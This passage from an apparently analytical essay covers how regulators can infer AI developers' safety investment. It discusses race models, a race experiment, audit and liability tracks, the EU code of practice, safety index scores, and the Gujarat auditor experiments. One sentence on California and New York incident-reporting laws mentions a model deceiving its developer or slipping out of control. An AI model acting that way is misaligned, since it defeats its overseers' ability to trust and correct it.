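Continuing to race is also poor evidence that a company thinks the risk is low. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies with enough competitors keep racing even when they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, a company might expect to lose 30 from the risk of catastrophe, whoever builds AGI, and to gain 20 if it wins the race. Winning is then worth −10, but dropping out is worth −30 if a rival would win instead, so the company stays in.

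The number of competitors also affects how a regulator should interpret a slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of companies exceeds a critical level. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies spend some of them on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

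Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry might speed up development. The estimate covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down less than the rule would require, and much of the benefit is lost.

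These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into making models more capable. Impatience, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates, explain less than a tenth of their willingness to go that fast. Gan attributes the rest to competition for commercial leadership and infers the strength of the rivalry from it. But companies that thought catastrophe less likely would choose the same speed with less rivalry, so their speed alone can't show whether they feel strong competitive pressure or underestimate the risk.

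### Slowing down when rivals can't see it

A developer can also invest in safety by accepting delay. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking developers would do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the developers do. If the leading developer's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both developers' profits. Each developer can race at full speed or pace itself by keeping level with safety knowledge. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

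When the danger of going too fast is low, both developers race. When it is high, they can sustain pacing, and racing by both is no longer stable because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its behavior on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If disasters occur at a constant rate whenever capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both patterns are possible when that rate is between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

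Within that range, two pairs of developers with the same costs, beliefs and rules could behave in opposite ways because the developers in one pair expect restraint from each other and those in the other pair do not. An analyst who attributed the difference to costs would wrongly conclude that delay was more expensive for the developers that raced. The methods in the earlier cases would all have this problem, since they attribute differences in behaviour to differences in firms or in the rules they face.

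Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A developer may have a more capable model than the one it has released, and its rival can't respond to progress it hasn't seen. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a disaster rate of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 times a developer's initial rate of profit. Racing in secret is worth 0.36 if the rival finds out immediately, but up to 0.44 if the rival takes a long time to find out. Pacing therefore breaks down when the delay exceeds about a quarter of a time unit. If the danger is low enough, pacing fails even when rivals see each other's progress immediately, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

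A regulator who sees a developer release models more slowly can't tell whether it is developing them more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals learn of new capabilities. These evaluators would also help an analyst compare internal progress with releases. However, Fudenberg and Koh's model can't be used to infer how much a company spends on safety research, because in it safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever developers do.

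### An experiment with pairs of competitors

All of these models assume that companies choose well in their own interest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or half of that in a tie.

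A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. An analyst who looked only at the penalty might conclude that participants hardly cared about losing their earnings.

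Their rivals' behaviour appeared to matter more. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to matter. After a round where both played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% in one version of the analysis and 27% in another.

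The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant only in the first version, and barely so (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they describe them as associations rather than proof of cause. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an unsafe AI developer may harm the public.

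Even so, the experiment suggests a problem for inference. If a regulator raises a fine while a company is falling behind, the company's position may make it less careful while the fine makes it more careful, so its behaviour may not change. To separate the two effects, the analyst would need to know where the company stood in the race and what its rivals had just done.

### One response, two conclusions

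Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and, on the same day, starts paying a tenth of their safety costs. A year later, the model's developer is doing less safety work and the product companies are doing more. The regulator can see the direction of both changes, but not their size or their effect on the final products.

In the example based on Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum of 0.45 reduces final safety from 0.50 to 0.45. The developer stops investing because the specialist now has to reach the minimum without its help. The subsidy makes compliance cheaper for the specialist, but not by enough to make up for the developer's withdrawal.

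In Tsoy's model, the subsidy makes it cheaper for companies to collect their own data. They then pay less for the provider's safety training, so the provider collects 8,100 data points instead of 10,000. Cheaper data collection also raises the companies' target from 300 to about 322, if quadrupling the data halves the accident costs that training can remove. Each company collects more than enough to replace what the provider has cut, so the products become safer.

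| | Laufer and colleagues: before | After | Tsoy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Each product company's contribution | 0.25 | 0.45 | 200 | 232 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.45 | 300 | 322 |

The regulator could have told the two explanations apart by introducing the minimum first and the subsidy a year later. The developer would have cut its safety work when the minimum took effect if Laufer and colleagues' model is right, but only when the subsidy began if Tsoy's is.

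If both measures are already in force, the regulator can check how the products compare with the minimum. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum can reduce safety only when the product exactly meets it, so products well above the minimum would rule out that explanation. Products exactly at the minimum would fit either model, since companies in Tsoy's model would also stop there if the minimum exceeded their target. The regulator would then need to repeat the safety tests the products took before the rules changed.

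## Letting AI developers choose their rules: proposals and the EU code

A regulator can also give AI developers a choice of rules and learn from what they choose, as in the theory of menus for bus contracts. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed such a choice in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal column of March 2026. He argues that current AI rules can do harm, and describes companies that dropped hiring algorithms because the legal risk wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms had judged candidates more on merit than people alone did. Someone who saw only that the companies dropped the algorithms might conclude that the algorithms had been discriminating.

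*WSJ Opinion*, a summary of the column, describes the alternative, which lets developers choose between two tracks. On the audit track, a developer gives a certified auditor full access in return for lighter compliance duties. On the liability track, it discloses nothing but pays the full social cost of any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. The audit track should attract safe developers and deter risky ones.

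### The two tracks in numbers

Suppose the audit track costs a developer $1 million a year plus a fine if it fails the audit. A safe developer has a 1% chance of failing and a risky one has a 40% chance. An accident does $500 million of harm, and its yearly probability is 1% for the safe developer and 10% for the risky one. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are

audit track = 1 + fine × chance of failing the audit

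liability track = 500 × accident risk

| | Safe developer | Risky developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability track | 5 | 50 | |
| Audit track, fine of 100 | 2 | 41 | Both choose the audit |
| Audit track, fine of 200 | 3 | 81 | Only the safe developer chooses the audit |
| Audit track, fine of 500 | 6 | 201 | Both choose liability |

Any fine between $122.5 million and $400 million separates the two kinds of developer. To set one, the regulator has to know roughly how often each kind would fail an audit. If lax auditors failed risky developers only 10% of the time, a $200 million fine would no longer keep those developers off the audit track.

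Even with a well-chosen fine, the liability track would attract the safest developers as well as the most dangerous, so the choice of track would not neatly separate safe developers from risky ones. A developer with an accident risk of 0.1% would expect to pay only $0.5 million on the liability track, less than the basic cost of an audit.

A risky developer that believes it is safe expects the audit track to cost $3 million and the liability track $5 million. It therefore chooses the audit track, where its true expected cost is $81 million. Start-ups that are still learning how their own systems behave could easily make this mistake. If 10 of every 100 developers on the audit track had made it, about 6 of those 10 would pass their first audit and continue to look safe.

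Limited liability causes a worse problem. Suppose each developer has only $50 million in assets. With a fine of $200 million, the audit track costs the safe developer $1.5 million and the risky one $21 million, while the liability track costs them $0.5 million and $5 million, so both choose liability. If the regulator lowered the fine to $5 million, the risky developer would choose the audit and the safe one would still choose liability. Anyone who read those choices as Fryer intends would misclassify both developers. With these figures, no fine separates the two correctly unless each has more than $130 million in assets.

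The example also treats accident risk as fixed, when it depends on how much a developer invests in safety. A precaution that costs $2 million and lowers the accident risk by one percentage point would save a developer $5 million on the liability track, but it would save nothing on the audit track unless it improved the developer's chance of passing. A regulator who correctly inferred from a developer's choice of track that it was safe would still need to make sure it stayed safe.

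### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from the problem of mistaken or differing beliefs. Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Suppose a new AI system would bring $30 million of benefits, all to its developer, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of doing $500 million of harm. On that estimate, the expected harm is $50 million, so the developer should not release the system. But a developer that puts the chance at 2% expects to be charged only $10 million, and releases it.

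If the regulator knew what the developer believed, she could correct for this by charging five times the harm. Since she doesn't know, she might impose the same charge on a developer that judges risk correctly. That developer would then hold back a system with a 1% risk and $20 million of benefits, although the expected harm is only $5 million.

Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator make the decision instead of the developer. She first chooses between releasing the system immediately and trying it in a sandbox, a restricted setting such as a beta test. After a trial, she decides whether to release or withdraw the system. In the example, suppose a trial costs $5 million and reliably shows whether the system is harmful. Immediate release is worth −$20 million on average. A trial is worth $22 million, because there is a 90% chance it will show that the system is safe to release.

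In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society. The policy depends on trials that reveal harm before it becomes serious, which may not be possible if the harm appears only when millions of people use a system or when someone sets out to misuse it. The recommendation has changed with the model. In a January 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even with limited liability, provided that tests were cheap. In another version, they recommend testing and regulatory approval but do not promise an efficient result.

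A regulator who follows this policy learns about the system but not about its developer's safety investment, because a good result could come from years of careful work or from a system that was never very dangerous.

### Competing to be safest

Marco Bornstein and colleagues propose an auction. Developers submit their models to a regulator, who rejects any that fall below a minimum standard and rewards those that are safer than their competitors'. It is an all-pay auction because developers who lose don't get back the money they spent on safety.

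In a simplified version, two developers have already met the minimum and compete for one reward, such as faster approval. Each knows how much it values the reward, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything up to $100 million. In the standard solution, a developer that values the reward at v million dollars spends v²/200 million dollars on extra safety. One that values it at $80 million spends $32 million, and one that values it at $40 million spends $8 million. An observer who could measure the extra safety and knew what it cost to produce could calculate how much the developer values the reward.

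The auction therefore reveals more about safety investment than Fryer's tracks do, but it requires the regulator to rank models correctly by safety. If the regulator ranks them by test scores, developers will compete to raise their scores, much as European carmakers competed to lower their emissions in laboratory tests.

### Making careless developers opt out

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), studies what a regulator can achieve if she can observe a system's behaviour in tests but not its inner workings. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that caps its price according to the test evidence. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect a loss and every compliant one to expect a profit.

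Suppose the rule is that a system must handle more than 90% of cases safely. The regulator can screen providers without knowing their systems' success rates by charging $9 million for a licence that lets a provider earn $10 million if its system handles one randomly drawn case safely, and nothing otherwise. A provider whose system succeeds 80% of the time expects to earn $8 million and stays out, while one whose system succeeds 95% of the time expects $9.5 million and enters.

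Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the non-compliant possibilities form a "credal set", meaning that borderline cases count as non-compliant and, more importantly, so does any random mixture of non-compliant systems.

A checklist of separate requirements can easily break this condition. Suppose each test question leads to a safe answer, one that helps a hacker, or one that helps a poisoner, and a system must give each kind of harmful answer less than 5% of the time. One system helps hackers 8% of the time and never helps poisoners, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to one of the two at random gives each kind of harmful answer 4% of the time and passes without improving either system.

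The regulator can't prevent this with a better licence. The mixture's average earnings are halfway between those of the two systems, so if both make a loss, the mixture does too. But an honest provider with a single system that gives each harmful answer 4% of the time produces exactly the same evidence, and it would also make a loss. The regulator can avoid the dilemma by requiring the combined rate of harmful answers to be below 5%, since the mixture's combined rate is 8%.

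The result assumes that providers know how their systems will perform, care only about expected profit, and face tests that resemble real use. It would also be hard to apply to rare disasters. Suppose the rule requires an accident risk below 1 in 10,000, and a licence is worth $1 billion if no accident occurs. The entry fee would then have to be $999.9 million. A provider with twice the permitted risk would expect to lose only $100,000 by entering, so a tiny error in its revenue forecast could change its decision.

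### The EU's voluntary code

AI developers already face one choice of this kind. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

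The Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for companies that signed on whether they followed the code. This would give them more predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

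These benefits are not designed to separate careful developers from careless ones, and smaller fines could appeal more to the careless ones. Suppose signing halves a possible fine of $100 million but commits a developer to $3 million of extra work. A careless developer with a 40% chance of being fined would sign, because it would save $20 million in fines on average. A careful developer with a 2% chance would save only $1 million, so it would not sign unless the lighter paperwork saved it at least another $2 million.

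Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed in full in April 2026 and 21 by September, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The September list omitted eight of the earlier companies and added one. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the Commission's page does not explain the changes.

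xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright requirements. Meta didn't sign any of the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also complained that the code included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

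Companies that signed the EU code gave reasons besides safety. OpenAI called it a workable way to meet EU rules and to grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral, a French developer, joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, then signed after the Commission refused. Before Microsoft signed, its president said he welcomed direct contact with the EU's AI Office.

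Legal cost, politics and market position could each explain these choices even if the companies did not differ in safety. A company with a large legal department may find it cheaper to prove compliance its own way than to accept terms it considers vague. American companies were also choosing during a political dispute in which the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. Mistral, whose home market is Europe, had more to lose than Meta by offending European customers and officials.

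Meta's later choices help narrow down its motives. In August 2026 it accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, 2026). It also signed a voluntary American accord whose members agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Since Meta accepts some voluntary rules and some European ones, its refusal of this code fits an objection to the code's terms better than a general hostility to oversight.

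Letting developers sign individual chapters of the code reveals more about their objections than a single yes or no would. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which showed that it objected to the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter but signed none, so objections to copyright and transparency alone don't explain its refusal, unless it feared that signing any chapter would weaken its case against the others.

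### Whether signing predicts safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a way to check whether signatories are more careful. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows overall scores (a C is worth 2) and grades in two of the areas.

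| Developer | EU code | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Declined | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No public position | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | D- | D |
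| DeepSeek | No public position | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | F | F |

The four developers that signed in full average 1.82, and the four that signed nothing average 0.89. If four of these eight had signed at random, the signatories would have scored at least this well about 7% of the time, so the gap is suggestive at best. Three of the four that signed nothing are Chinese companies that work under a different legal system and have taken no public position on the code. Without them, Meta is the only non-signatory left to compare, and it scored lower than three of the signatories and much higher than the fourth, Mistral.

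Part of the link is also automatic, because signing the code is one of the ten indicators behind the institute's grade for information sharing. But the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks don't include it and follow much the same pattern, with the top three signatories doing well and Mistral failing.

Later changes in rank did not follow signatures either. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing the safety chapter. Seven of the nine developers had also signed commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included publishing a safety framework, but two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one by the time of the index.

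The grades are an imperfect measure of safety practice and do not measure safety investment. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and has to assume it is true. It acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one, and gives spending on protecting models from theft as an example of something it can't assess. Only five of the nine developers answered its survey, and the institute counts an answer in a company's favour. It also gives companies credit for supporting a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a careful developer might reasonably oppose that call. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators.

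The evidence was also too early to show how developers behave once the Commission can fine them, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. Two days before that date, OpenAI set out how its work matched the code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). Late in August the Commission asked companies for information about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply a violation. If it asked signatories and non-signatories the same questions, it could compare the two groups using information they had not chosen to publish.

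### Responses to state laws in America

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers less choice. According to the Future of Life Institute, both require companies to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Researchers may find no difference in behaviour to compare between the two states, because the largest developers do business in both and can meet the stricter deadline everywhere.

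Companies' most visible response has been to publish more about safety. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their safety frameworks. Anthropic published a compliance document explaining how it would detect and report incidents under the California and EU rules. OpenAI reported in the institute's survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, though the law applies with or without such a policy. The institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Longer frameworks are therefore weak evidence of greater investment in safety.

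Lobbying costs more, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed it. Groups with ties to Google and Meta also opposed the RAISE Act. When a trade association opposes a bill, it is unclear how strongly any one member objects. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, took no public position on SB 53, and endorsed a similar bill in Illinois in 2026. Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI has some of the lowest safety grades.

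In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped start, has raised more than $125 million to fight regulation it considers burdensome, including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly. In principle, a donation puts a lower bound on what a rule is worth to the donor. If Anthropic expected its $20 million to raise the chance of safeguards by one percentage point, and cared only about profit, the safeguards must have been worth at least $2 billion to it. But nobody outside the company knows what effect it expected, and it could value safeguards that highly because they slow down rivals or prevent disasters, or because its managers believe in them.

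Among the companies' responses, a retreat from earlier promises most worried the institute's experts. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced unilateral commitments, including one to consider pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. Stuart Russell, one of the experts, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe".

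A developer might promise less because of the ratchet effect while still working as carefully as before. Or it might be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race. That would also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that companies in several countries stop together under terms everyone can verify. Or it might have decided to spend less on safety. Records of the staff and computing power each company assigned to safety before and after it changed its promises, and of how long it delayed releases, could help tell these explanations apart, but developers are not obliged to publish them.

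## Factory audits in Gujarat and audits of AI developers

An auditor with access to a developer's payroll, computing logs and release schedule could measure much of its safety investment directly. The regulator would then have less need to guess what the developer wants or believes. But she would have to rely on the auditor, and she usually can't see how carefully he works either. Economists tested how serious this problem is in Gujarat, India, where private auditors measure factory pollution.

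### When the factory hires the auditor

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who had to visit the plant in three seasons, measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, because the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

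The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Factories paid about $480 on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200.

The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old system. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers picked by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat $900. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate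 half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect this, and the board never saw the results. The table shows approximate shares for all pollutants, based on the researchers' estimates.

| | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned by lottery |
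|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new rules cut false reports by about 80%. The false figures tended to be just inside the limit. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there and 59% above it. If factories had produced this cluster by aiming to just meet the limit, the colleges would have found it too.

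The lottery led the same audit firms to report more truthfully, so its effect wasn't only due to bringing in more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported fewer readings within the legal limit at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that chose and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if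 auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases with a reading below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases with a reading over ten times the limit.

The researchers can't tell which of the changes mattered most, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The board adopted the experiment's design in its guidelines in early 2015, according to GlobalDev, a development research blog.

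### What extra inspections added

The board also sends its own inspectors, who have no client to please but can't visit every plant often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, on 960 plants, including those in the audit experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, received extra inspections. Each was to have one in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research centre that ran the fieldwork. Recently retired board staff helped raise the average from about two inspections a year to four (3ie, 2019).

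Inspectors cited the plants that received extra inspections for more violations, but those plants complied only slightly more often. Their average pollution was about 0.02 standard deviations lower than that of comparable plants, well within the margin of error.

One explanation is that the extra visits went to ordinary plants, whereas inspectors who choose for themselves go where they expect trouble. To measure the value of this discretion, the researchers built a structural model from the board's files. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they sorted every letter, order and invoice into sequences of moves. In one sequence, the board inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed equipment two weeks later. After two more inspections, the board ordered it to close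 again. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June.

In the model, the board can inspect, warn, punish or leave the plant alone, and after each move the plant can comply or ignore the board. The researchers can infer costs from these choices. Suppose a plant ignores a warning but buys a $2,000 filter after a closure order. If it is minimising its costs, the filter must have been worth less than $2,000 to it after the warning and at least $2,000 after the order, because it then expected a heavier loss from doing nothing. The researchers also surveyed plants about their spending on pollution equipment.

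The experiment added inspections that were unrelated to the board's suspicions, which the files alone did not contain. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the treatment group, and the researchers found no significant difference in how these officials treated treatment and control plants after similar inspection results. The same model of penalties could therefore apply to both groups.

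Duflo and colleagues estimate that the board targeted its discretionary inspections at the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In simulations, inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost plants about half as much as one in the control group, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

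The board achieved this with poor information about who was polluting, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The size of the benefit from discretion is less certain because the researchers estimated it with a model that relied on incomplete data. When the files showed no reply from a plant, they recorded that it had ignored the board, even though it might have trained its staff or run its filters for longer without reporting it.

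### Who would hire the auditors of AI developers

Illinois plans to require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California plans a registry of AI auditors. Gujarat already had annual audits and certified auditors when almost three readings in ten were false. Neither measure therefore guarantees honest reports, which depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditor.

Several American proposals let AI developers hire their own auditors, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme that lets the state approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates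 would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813, as proposed, offered stronger protection from lawsuits to developers that met a private body's standards. The more valuable the certificate, the more a developer gains from finding a lenient verifier. Under the voluntary American accord that Meta signed, each company also hires its own auditor.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, who would come from outside organisations and work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could see things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss, such as an unreleased model or researchers moving from safety work to a product launch. Since the pledges are voluntary, each company can decide whom to admit and what they may see, unless it hands those decisions to someone else. A regulator would learn nothing from an evaluator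 who can report only to the company's managers.

Working closely with a company may also erode an evaluator's independence. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest under different rules, but the auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

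A regulator could copy Gujarat's rules by charging developers a fee, assigning evaluators from an approved list by lottery, and having a second team repeat a random share of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, and evaluators would need that time at an AI company. The second team could rerun a safety test or recount the computing power a project used. It would have more trouble checking a judgement, such as whether a project that makes a model more obedient counts as safety work or product development.

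Gujarat's auditors also had an easier quantity to measure. They sampled a plant's pollution directly, so they didn't need to know what the plant had spent to reduce it. An auditor of an AI developer can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She can measure the staff, computing power and delay that the developer devotes to preventing one, but she would still need to estimate how that investment affects the risk.

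### Private regulators and insurers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a larger role for private organisations. A government would set target outcomes, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better monitoring technology than a government could build. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators might oversee.

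A private regulator's effort is also hidden from the government that pays it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that can either invest in good detection methods or save the money. A government that can't tell which regulators have invested gains nothing by paying them all a flat fee, since the careless ones would keep more of it. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught also fails, because developers who see that their regulator is thorough will behave safely, and the regulator will earn no bounties.

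Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Suppose thorough monitoring of one developer costs $1 million a year and the payment is $2 million. A thorough regulator makes $1 million. A careless regulator spends nothing and its developer cuts corners, but the regulator keeps the full $2 million unless the government finds out. Carelessness is therefore more profitable unless the government finds out more than half the time. A payment of $10 million would lower that threshold to 10%. The government still has to uncover some failures itself, and even a very large payment may not be enough if a failure becomes visible only through a rare catastrophe.

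AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to certification because insurers would have their own money at stake. Cohen suggested the same kind of insurance for shipowners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers can use, including premiums based on each customer's risk, deductibles, inspections and refusal to cover careless firms. Insurance reduces harm only if these tools outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers who won customers by setting premiums too low, or who encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

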